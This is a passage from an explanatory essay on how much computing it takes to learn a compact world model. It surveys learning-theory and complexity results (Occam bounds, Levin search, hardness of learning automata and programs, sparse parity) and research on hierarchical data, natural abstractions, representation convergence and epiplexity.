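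Another objection is that the model may not fit in a graphics card's memory. One commenter counted each of 1e14 synapses as a one-byte parameter, for a total of 100 terabytes. Even with 100 times fewer parameters, stored in two bits each, the model would take up 250 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 has 32. For similar reasons, Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics processors. Byrnes's low estimate of what a person knows answers the objection well for a finished model, but less well for one that is still learning. In 2024 he suggested that most of the cortex's capacity may hold a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, each kept in case evidence for it builds up. A developer could delete these only after training, so a card with enough memory to run the model might not have enough to train it.

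Readers also disagreed about whose learning to count. One argued that a brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of training in which adults take an active part, and knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. Byrnes replied that bright, curious people can teach themselves almost anything with a library or the internet. He guessed that an AI with the right algorithm could manage with some simulated blocks to stack and free access to the internet, especially YouTube. But that AI would be learning from culture, as children do, so his 2e22 FLOP would be the computing needed to absorb what people already know. The Nicaraguan children are better evidence because they had no grammar to copy, but they had one another, and inventing a language is very different from inventing science.

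In the same discussion, one commenter thought forecasts should also give some weight to amounts of computing closer to evolution's, since evolution had much more data than a single lifetime provides. Someone replied that evolution seems insanely inefficient. That may well be true, but nobody knows how much of the 1e41 FLOP a better search could have avoided.

Because evolution proceeds by small steps, one reader reasoned that the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own, and that researchers might need a long time to find them all. Another replied that this doesn't apply to people who copy a finished brain. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same reader suggested that rats may already have all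 the fundamental insights, and that evolution needed the remaining time for practical matters such as supplying a larger brain with oxygen. If so, evolution did almost all of the searching before humans existed.

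## Is finding a short description of data hard in general?

The human genome is small, but evolution took an enormous number of steps to find it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a machine can infer from examples, explains how this can happen by separating the number of examples a learner needs from the amount of computing it needs. A learner needs few examples to learn a rule with a short description, but finding that rule may take more computing than anyone will ever have.

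### How many examples a short rule needs

Suppose a learner sees descriptions of mushrooms, each with a label saying whether the mushroom is poisonous, and wants a rule that predicts the labels of new ones. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, showed that anyone with a fast way of finding nearly the shortest rule that fits the data also has a fast way of learning to predict. In a simple form of the underlying bound, a rule L bits long is probably accurate if it fits this many random examples:

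m = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the chance that the rule's error rate exceeds ε.

Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter, also titled *Occam's Razor*, gives a short proof. A rule counts as bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule fits *m* independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most 2^L rules of L bits, so the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most 2^L × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

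For example, take a rule of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, with an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of failure:

(1,000 × 0.693 + 13.8) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 71,000 examples

This is few examples for choosing among 1e301 possible rules. A rule twice as long needs only about twice as many examples, though the number of possible rules rises to 1e602. For a rule as large as Zheng and Meister's 4 gigabytes, the formula gives about 2.2e12 yes-or-no examples. An eye sends the brain that many bits in about four waking days. The comparison is rough because the proof requires independent examples, and successive glimpses of a scene are not independent.

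The formula applies no matter how the learner got the rule, whether by calculation, inheritance or a lucky guess. It therefore doesn't provide a way to find a rule or an estimate of how long the search will take.

The rule also doesn't have to be the shortest. Kearns and Vazirani require only that its length grow more slowly than the number of examples. This excludes a table that stores every example, which fits the data perfectly but grows as fast as the data and can't predict new examples.

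*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common idea that Occam-style bounds prove Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The proof depends on how many rules the learner chooses among, and length matters only because there are few short rules. The proof would work equally well for 2^L very long programs, as long as someone listed them before seeing the data. So the bound gives a reason to trust a short rule that fits the data, but not to expect that such a rule exists.

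### Trying every program

The most direct way to compress data would be to find the shortest program that prints it, but no program can do this for all data. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first string whose shortest program is at least a billion bits long. This second program would contain little more than the first program and the number one billion. If it is under a billion bits long, it prints a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, replacing one billion with a large enough number leads to the same contradiction.

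In practice, the trouble is that some programs run for a very long time before printing anything and others run forever, and there is no general way to tell which are which. A time limit removes this problem. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is

K^*t*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps

where *t* depends on the length of *x*. A computer can find this by running every program up to the limit, starting with the shortest, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit.

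In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that doesn't need to know the time limit in advance. It works on any problem where a computer can check an answer quickly. The search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a share of about 1/2^L of the time. If that program would solve the problem in T steps when run alone, the search solves it in about

2^L × T steps

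For a given program, the factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem becomes, so in theory Levin's search is nearly as good as the best possible method. But the factor is huge even for tiny programs. For a program of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, it is 1.3e30. The table shows how much of the search some large amounts of computing could cover if testing each program took just one operation.

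| Computing available | FLOP | Longest program the search could reach |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e24 | 80 bits |
| Grok 4's training run | 5e26 | 89 bits |
| All of evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 1e41 | 136 bits |

Even the lowest estimate of what a person knows, about 1e7 bits, is far too much to find by trying programs one after another, so neither brains nor AI systems can be finding their models that way. Like evolution, they must use feedback from partial successes, or clues in the data, to skip almost all of the possibilities.

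### The smallest rule that fits

Could a cleverer method find short rules quickly for any data? Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that fast methods can solve. NP contains P and also covers any yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if it may not be able to find one quickly. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Ya Libnan, *AI’s assault on the impossible*, 2026). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most researchers suspect that no such method exists (Quanta Magazine, *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge*, 2023), but nobody has proved it.

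Finding a short rule is like solving a Sudoku in that a proposed answer is easy to check. If the rule runs quickly, a computer can easily measure its length and test it on the examples.

An early hardness result concerns finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one letter at a time, switch between a fixed number of internal states, and accept or reject the string at the end. For instance, an automaton needs only two states to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Given some strings to accept and some to reject, finding the smallest automaton that gets them all right is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, proved that unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee an automaton smaller than the square of the minimum size, or the cube, or any other fixed power. The cube is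 already a loose limit, since it would allow a million states where 100 are enough.

Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) showed in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that, for any ε > 0, it is hard to find an automaton within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the smallest one that fits the sample, where *n* is the size of the sample. This is close to the worst possible result. A learner can always build an automaton about as large as the sample by storing every example, so a fast method can guarantee hardly any compression.

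The difficulty depends on which examples the learner has. Pitt and Warmuth describe a fast method for finding the smallest automaton when the sample includes every string up to a certain length. If even a small fraction of those strings is missing, the problem becomes NP-hard again.

These theorems also don't rule out learning to predict what an automaton will do, because a learner may write its rule in another form. For example, finding a rule of the form "either all of these conditions hold, or all of those" is NP-hard if the learner must write it that way, but fast methods can learn to predict the same answers if they may use a different type of formula.

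Programs are the most general way to write a rule. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) settled a question about learning them that had been open for three decades. He proved that, given a source of labelled examples, it is NP-hard to tell two cases apart. In the first, a fast program of size *s* predicts every label. In the second, even programs somewhat larger than *s* do barely better than chance, however long they run. The proof uses reductions that make random choices, a standard technique. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) later proved a stronger hardness result for a problem that the 2022 proof relies on, and it is nearly the strongest that researchers consider possible.

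In Hirahara's construction, a computer can easily find a rule that fits the data by solving simultaneous equations, but it is hard to find out whether that rule has a much shorter equivalent. A system that only has to predict could use the long rule, but Ruthenis's plan for a compact world model that people can read would need the short one.

### Secret codes as learning problems

An NP-hard problem may still be easy for most inputs that arise in practice, because a proof of NP-hardness concerns only the worst-case inputs. Cryptography gives stronger evidence of hardness, because a secret code is useless if an eavesdropper can read most messages.

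*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) treats an eavesdropper as a learner. Suppose Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, who wants to read Alice's messages, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each gives her an encrypted message paired with its original text, which is an example of correct decryption. The decryption rule has a short description, since Alice's key is short and the decryption program is small. But if Eve could quickly learn the rule from her examples, she could read Alice's messages. So if encryption of this kind is secure, no fast method can learn its decryption rule from examples, even though the rule has a short description.

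Kearns and Valiant then looked for the simplest rules with this property. They proved that a fast way of learning logical formulae, finite automata or a simplified type of neural network would break RSA, a widely used code, and factor certain large numbers. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. The learner's rule can take any form that runs quickly, so changing the type of formula no longer helps. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, showed that shallow networks of the simple units common in deep learning are also hard to learn, assuming that certain very simple programs can produce random-looking bits.

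Kearns and Valiant's proofs would no longer show that learning is hard if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, which quantum computers could do in principle. But an earlier result, published by Oded Goldreich and colleagues in 1986, shows that some small logical circuits are impossible to learn quickly if any one-way function exists, meaning a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

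### One-way functions and compression

Goldreich's result needs a one-way function, which is a function *f* that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time but can't efficiently reverse. More exactly, given *f*(*x*) for a random input *x*, any polynomial-time method, even a randomized one, finds an input with that output with a probability that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of *x*'s length. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because multiplying is easy but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. No one has proved that any one-way function exists.

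Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^*t* is "mildly hard on average" to compute. This means that for some polynomial *p*, every fast method gets K^*t* wrong on at least a fraction 1/*p*(*n*) of *n*-bit strings, for all large enough *n*. If *p*(*n*) is *n*², for example, the required error rate on 1,000-bit strings is one in a million. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit *t*(*n*) of at least (1 + ε)*n* steps, for any fixed ε above zero. It also holds for the harder task of producing the shortest program as well as its length.

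To see why one-way functions exist if compression is hard, consider a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for *t* steps, and returns the length and the program's output. This function is easy to compute, but inverting it means finding a program of the given length that prints the given string within *t* steps. Anyone who could reliably do that could find the shortest program that prints the string in that time by trying length 1, then 2, and so on until one worked.

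The opposite direction uses pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. The longer string has a short description, namely the generator and the seed, while a truly random string almost never has one. A fast method for computing K^*t* would therefore distinguish the two. But a method that is usually right might still be wrong on every string from the generator, because such strings are very rare. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that a method that is right often enough can't be wrong on all of them.

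*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit on what an efficient procedure can recover about a string's description from the string alone. But the theorem averages over all strings equally, and nearly all of them are incompressible noise, which is nothing like the data from a camera. A procedure that always gives *n* as the length of an *n*-bit string's shortest description is nearly right almost every time, and the hardness lies in improving on that answer.

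Prediction has a similar limit, and this one matters more for world models. Liu and Pass cite a 1990 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin about universal extrapolation, in which a learner sees the beginning of a string that some fast program produced using random bits and has to continue it as the program might have. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that this is feasible for all fast programs if and only if there are no one-way functions. So if secure codes are possible, no efficient learner can predict everything that follows simple rules.

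### Sparse parity

The sparse parity problem can be pictured as a lamp wired to 1,000 switches, of which only ten matter. The lamp is on when an odd number of those ten are on. Each example shows a random setting of all 1,000 switches and whether the lamp is on. There are 2.6e23 ways to choose ten switches, so naming the right ones takes only 78 bits. After 100 examples, the chance that at least one wrong set of ten still fits them all is about two in ten million.

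Finding the set is much harder. Testing one wrong set takes about two examples on average, or 20 switch readings, so trying every set takes around 5e24 operations, five times the lifetime estimate. A learner also gets no sign that it is getting close. With nine of the right switches and one wrong one, its predictions are still no better than chance, because the missing switch reverses the answer half the time.

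There is a shortcut if the examples contain no errors. Each example gives an equation about which switches matter, and with a little over 1,000 examples a computer can solve the equations in roughly 1,000³ = 1e9 steps, which takes a PC well under a second. If the lamp sometimes gives a wrong reading, the equations contradict one another and this method fails. Computer scientists believe that the number of steps needed for the noisy version grows like *n* to a power proportional to *k*, where *n* is the number of switches and *k* is how many of them matter.

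Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works on sparse parity. The experiments used 15 network designs and problems with 10, 20 or 30 switches, of which two, three or four mattered. None of the networks had a built-in preference for rules with few switches. For every design and problem size, there was at least one learning rate at which training found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts.

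The networks usually seemed to learn nothing for a long time and then improved suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights for the relevant switches had been growing gradually all along, before the error rate fell. The networks weren't just searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million training runs did.

The growth occurs because the training signal that separates relevant switches from irrelevant ones is tiny. In a simple case that Barak and colleagues analysed, with *n* switches of which *k* matter, the average adjustment for a relevant switch differs from that for an irrelevant one by about *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2). Measuring a difference that small takes about *n*^(*k*−1) examples. That is around 900 examples for 30 switches of which three matter, and 1e27 for the lamp with 1,000 switches of which ten matter.

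Gradient descent can find a hidden rule without trying every possibility, but the computing it needs still grows about as fast as theory predicts. Methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data need on the order of *n*^*k* measurements, and the experiments came close to that limit. The scaling got worse on larger problems, and widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain width.

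Someone who could flip the switches one at a time and watch the lamp would find the ten that matter after 1,000 flips, or a few thousand if the lamp were unreliable. Experiments also make finite automata much easier to learn. But *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that logical formulae and several more powerful kinds of automaton remain hard to learn even for someone who can ask about any case. This result relies on the same assumptions about codes that Kearns and Valiant used.

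### Results from 2026

Nobody has yet proved any of the assumptions behind these results, and in 2026 one related assumption turned out to be false. In July 2026, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* showed that circuits made only of AND and OR gates are hard to learn if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports that an OpenAI system proved the hypothesis false in October, and that the proof passed a check in the proof language Lean. These circuits may still be hard to learn, but the July argument no longer shows it.

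The new method for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. It therefore doesn't settle P versus NP or overturn the hardness results of Pitt and Warmuth and of Hirahara. In November OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This doesn't imply P ≠ NP, though the methods might help prove it, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

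Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not settle how hard learning is. As of 2022, Hirahara wrote, no one had shown that learning is NP-hard when the learner may write its rules in any form. NP problems could also be easy on average even if P ≠ NP. One-way functions would then not exist, and a 2021 result by Hirahara and Nanashima implies that a broad kind of learning would be feasible. A proof that P = NP might have little practical use, because a polynomial-time method can still be far too slow to run. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios that if P = NP, almost all codes would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

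### Encrypted data and ordinary data

If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can compress all compressible data. A file of encrypted zeros, for example, has a very short description, but someone without the key can't feasibly find it. As with the genome, a world model could fit in 4 gigabytes and still take a lot of computing to find.

But none of these theorems shows that the data a child gets are as hard to compress as an encrypted file. Cryptographers design codes to hide every clue, and nobody designed rocks and rivers to do that. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't give a FLOP count for a problem of a fixed size, such as learning how objects move.

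A learner can also ignore data that is hard to compress. Someone who sees an encrypted message can treat it as noise and still predict the weather or find the way home. A useful world model doesn't have to be the shortest possible description of everything its owner has seen, and accepting a longer description can make the search much easier. Kearns and Vazirani give the example of a rule that labels an example positive only when a few conditions from a long list all hold. Finding the smallest set of conditions that fits the data can be NP-hard, but a simple method finds a fairly small one. It first removes every condition that failed in a positive example, then keeps choosing whichever remaining condition rules out the most negative examples. With 10,000 examples and a true rule of five conditions, it selects at most about 46, however long the list was.

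In practice, computers have done well on many problems that are hard in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the *Computational Complexity* blog, argues that AI and other advances had already brought most of the good consequences of P = NP, while cryptography remained secure. If so, many useful problems must have structure that makes them easier than the worst cases. Sparse parity is hard because a partly correct answer is useless, but rules built up in layers can be much easier to find if the simpler layers are useful on their own. For example, someone with a rough idea of a rolling ball's speed can predict its path better than someone with no idea.

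## Why can learning systems find compact models at all?

Theorists train neural networks on invented data whose hidden rules they know exactly, so that they can measure how much a partly correct answer can help a search.

### Staircase functions

Suppose a rule depends on three inputs out of *d*, and each input is +1 or −1 at random. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two such rules:

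*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

Both rules have short descriptions, since a description mainly has to name the three inputs. Linear methods, which only adjust the weights on a fixed list of features, need at least on the order of *d*³ examples to learn either rule. A two-layer neural network can learn the sum from on the order of *d* examples, but it can't learn the lone product from so few.

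A network can learn the sum one input at a time. The sum averages +1 when *x*₁ is +1 and −1 when *x*₁ is −1, so the network can detect the effect of *x*₁ before it has learned anything about the other inputs. Once it takes *x*₁ into account, it can detect the effect of *x*₂, and after that the effect of *x*₃. The lone product averages zero whatever *x*₁ and *x*₂ are, so the network can't detect any effect until it considers all three inputs together.

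A rule has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues proved that, with on the order of *d* examples, a two-layer network can't learn a rule that lacks this property but can learn nearly any rule that has it.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then studied rules with some of the stairs missing. They define a rule's leap as the largest number of new inputs the network has to find at once when it learns the rule's terms in the best order. With *d* inputs and a leap of *k*, training takes about *d*^(*k*−1) steps, or about *d* steps if *k* is 1. The table gives the step counts for the lamp with 1,000 switches, ten of which matter, ignoring constant factors.

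| Rule | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| The product of all ten switches | 10 | 1e27 |
| The same, plus the product of five of them | 5 | 1e12 |
| A full staircase of ten terms | 1 | 1,000 |

The extra term makes the rule longer but reduces the search by 15 orders of magnitude. One experiment used 100 inputs and a rule whose four terms involved one, five, nine and fourteen of them. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another term.

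The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for one class of rules and a two-layer network, under some technical assumptions. The inputs in their proof are also independent of one another, unlike neighbouring pixels in an image. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to hierarchical staircases, in which each new term combines a few earlier ones.

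### The Random Hierarchy Model

A picture of a face contains eyes and a mouth, and each of these consists of edges. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with this kind of structure, which they call the Random Hierarchy Model. To make an example, a program picks one of *n* classes and replaces it with one of *m* equivalent strings, or synonyms, each *s* symbols long. It then replaces each symbol with one of that symbol's *m* synonyms, and so on for *L* levels. No string can stand for two different classes or symbols. The learner sees only the bottom row of symbols and the class name.

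The researchers found that networks with more layers than the data has levels learn the task from about

*n* × *m*^*L* examples

while the number of possible inputs is

*n* × *m*^((*s*^*L* − 1) ÷ (*s* − 1))

With ten classes, eight synonyms, three levels and pairs of symbols at each level, this gives

10 × 8³ = 5,120 examples

10 × 8⁷ ≈ 2e7 possible inputs

With six levels, a deep network would need about 2.6 million examples out of 8 × 10^57 possible inputs. Networks with a single hidden layer needed far more, a fixed fraction of all possible inputs.

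A deep network can identify synonymous pairs by counting how often each pair appears in each class. Within a class, synonyms appear equally often, while pairs with different meanings usually don't. Once the network treats synonyms as the same, it can in effect replace each pair with one symbol, which halves the length of the input, and then repeat the process one level up. It needs just enough examples for these differences in frequency to stand out from chance.

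The researchers tested this explanation by choosing rules that made every pair equally common in every class. The data were still hierarchical, but deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. Sparse parity is hard for the same reason. So a hierarchy makes learning easier only if its small parts are correlated with the answer.

The formula counts only examples, but *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the amount of computing stays manageable too. A deep network trained one layer at a time learns the model from roughly *m*^*L* examples in a polynomial number of training steps. The proof assumes that the network's layers match the way the data groups symbols, which makes learning easier. It also requires each layer to get a clean enough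 signal from the answer to avoid fitting the wrong thing, since later layers would build on the mistake.

Language models learn by predicting tokens rather than from class labels. In the Random Hierarchy Model, this takes about *v* × *m*^(*L*+1) examples, where *v* is the number of symbols at each level. The higher levels are hard to learn because each unknown rule between a clue and the token it helps to predict weakens the correlation between them, which multiplies the number of examples needed to detect it by *m*.

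Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, showed that a learner can avoid this by predicting its own internal symbols. Once it has worked out one level, it predicts that level's symbols instead of the raw tokens, so the clue and the target are always the same distance apart. It needs about *v* × *m*³ examples, apart from logarithmic factors, however many levels there are. With ten symbols, eight synonyms and six levels, that is 5,120 examples instead of 21 million. Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering method, under some conditions on the grammar, and found the same scaling in a network trained by gradient descent.

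They suggest this could help explain why language models need so much more text than a child does. Some neuroscientists think the cortex learns by predicting its own future activity, which is a similar method. If so, people may be able to learn from so little data partly because they predict the right things. But the mathematics applies to invented grammars, and real language has ambiguities that the Random Hierarchy Model rules out.

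### Is real data like this?

Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and the formula predicted that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is similar to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence because they chose plausible numbers of levels and synonyms instead of measuring them.

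*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test. A diffusion model generates pictures or text by removing noise. The researchers partly covered real examples with noise, had a diffusion model restore them, and recorded what had changed. If the data has a hierarchy, changing one hidden feature should change everything below it, so the changes should come in blocks. These blocks should be largest at the noise level where the overall subject starts to change. Wikipedia text showed this peak, and photographs broadly agreed with the prediction. The result supports a hierarchy but doesn't prove one, because other kinds of long-range structure might produce similar blocks.

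Until recently, the evidence from language was limited to small experiments that predicted text one character at a time. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked with tokens and measured two properties of text. The correlation between tokens fades with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum as the reader sees more of the preceding text, with the remaining gap shrinking as *n*^(−γ). With *P* tokens of training data, chance fluctuations are about 1/√*P* in size, so a model can detect only correlations stronger than that. More data therefore lets it use words from further back, and its avoidable error should fall as

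*P*^(−γ ÷ 2β)

This formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matched the learning curves of small language models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia. The theory doesn't assume a hierarchy, though a hierarchy could explain why correlations fade so slowly. The theory therefore mainly supports the other part of the explanation, that networks learn a pattern when they have enough data to detect the correlations it produces.

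### Compositional sparsity

Someone adding two 100-digit numbers on paper works with only two digits at a time, plus any carried digit. A function is compositionally sparse if a reasonable number of such steps, each using only a few inputs, can compute it. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, argue in *Position* (2025) that this property explains the success of deep learning. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a circuit can compute it with a polynomial number of gates, each taking only a few inputs.

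A deep network can have the same structure. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of *d* inputs with error ε, it needs on the order of *d* × ε^(−2) parameters, while a network with one hidden layer may need ε^(−*d*). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 1,000 parameters instead of 10 billion, ignoring constants. So if the useful regularities of the world can be computed efficiently, fairly compact networks can represent them.

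The argument doesn't show that training will find those networks. The decryption rules of secure codes are also compositionally sparse, yet they are hard to learn from examples, a limit Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge. Compositional sparsity therefore can't explain why a rolling ball is easier to predict than an encrypted file, since both have it.

The paper suggests that the search would be easier with separate training examples for each small step of the computation, because a learner can then acquire any efficiently computable function. Pupils get this kind of help with long division from worked sums, and language models get it from written explanations. As with the rest of culture, though, earlier generations had to discover those steps first.

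### Natural abstractions

A litre of air contains more than 1e22 molecules, but predicting whether a balloon will burst takes only a few numbers, such as the pressure inside it. The details of individual molecules mostly cancel out. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that much of the world is like this, so very different minds will settle on many of the same summaries, which he calls natural abstractions. If he is right, a learner doesn't have to pick its concepts from a vast number of equally good alternatives.

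In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) express part of this idea mathematically. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden variables, and ask when the first agent's variables must be a function of the second's. This is guaranteed for a variable if the parts of the system are independent of one another once its value is known, and if the first agent can still work out that value when any single part is left out. The bias of a coin tossed 1,000 times comes close to meeting both conditions. Once the bias is known, one toss reveals nothing about another, and the first 500 tosses give nearly the same estimate of the bias as the last 500.

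The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. But it assumes that the agents already predict equally well, so it doesn't show how much computing they used to reach that point. It also doesn't show how much of the world meets the conditions.

Researchers can test the broader claim on artificial networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and the researchers found that these representations were more alike in better models, even between image models and text models.

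In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measurements exaggerate this convergence. Representations with more numbers look more alike by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for both effects, the researchers randomly shuffled which picture went with which caption and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall similarity disappeared.

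The networks still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. If an image network places two photographs close together, a language network tends to place their captions close together. Chance adds little to this measure, because two unrelated networks that each list the ten nearest neighbours of every item in a set of 1,001 would share only about 1% of them.

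*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement isn't only local. For each network, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counted how many links two networks had in common. Even after the same correction, larger models generally shared more links. When the researchers also required the link lengths to match, the trend weakened and eventually flattened.

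So better networks increasingly group the same things together, but their exact distances match much less. This is some support for natural abstractions. But most of these networks learned from pictures and text that people had selected, so they may be converging on how people describe the world. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including gradient descent's tendency to settle on simple representations, which would mean the agreement partly reflects the training method.

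*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure doesn't prove that two networks represent the same thing. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions, which would be the most relevant test for a world model.

### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of what a learner can get from data, because it allows the shortest program to run for any length of time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers with limited computing. They consider only programs that assign probabilities to the data within *T* steps, and choose the program P that minimizes

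length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with this much computing can use. The second part is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. This is the two-part description from Grünwald's tutorial with a time limit added.

The output of a pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity. But no fast program can predict it without the seed, so it has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximum entropy. A truly random string also has almost no epiplexity, though its Kolmogorov complexity is high.

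Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a row 48 steps later under three rules.

| Rule | Unpredictable content | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15, which produces simple repetition | Low | Low |
| 30, which produces apparent chaos | High | Low |
| 54, which produces complex but partly regular patterns | Medium | High |

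Rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short and take the same amount of computing to run. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, kept improving on rule 54 as they trained, and made no progress on rule 30. Short laws of nature therefore don't guarantee that the world is easy to learn. How much a learner can find depends on what those laws produce.

A learner may also need a longer description than the one that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules, groups of cells form objects that move and collide. Someone who lacks the computing power to simulate every cell can still learn the kinds of object and how they behave. Like a chess player's store of learned patterns, this knowledge takes more bits than the rules do but makes prediction much faster.

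The definition limits how long the chosen program may run but not the search for it, so low epiplexity doesn't imply that learning takes little computing. In practice, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and count the training within the time limit. They estimate epiplexity from how far and for how long the error falls during training. By their estimates, the structure in a typical data set is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content, which is encouraging for building compact models.

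### Why learners need spare capacity

Learning a model usually takes more memory than storing the finished model. For example, to find out which two of 1,000 switches control a lamp, a learner could keep a running score for each of the 499,500 possible pairs. The answer takes only 19 bits to write down, but the learner can't tell which scores to discard until it has seen enough evidence.

Byrnes suggests that the cortex stores a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, which would work in much the same way. This could explain part of the gap he describes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* between the number of synapses and the much smaller number of bits a person learns.

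Artificial networks also have more parameters than they need once trained. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed the least important connections from AlexNet, an image classifier, and retrained the rest. This cut its parameters from 61 million to 6.7 million without making it less accurate.

A small network can be enough for a task but hard to train from the start. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks on simple image tasks, removed the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their original random values. Networks with 10% to 20% of the original connections, or even fewer, could then learn as quickly and as well as the full ones. With new random starting values, the same small networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin compared the successful small networks to winning lottery tickets. A large network contains many more combinations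 of connections and starting values, so it is more likely to include a good one.

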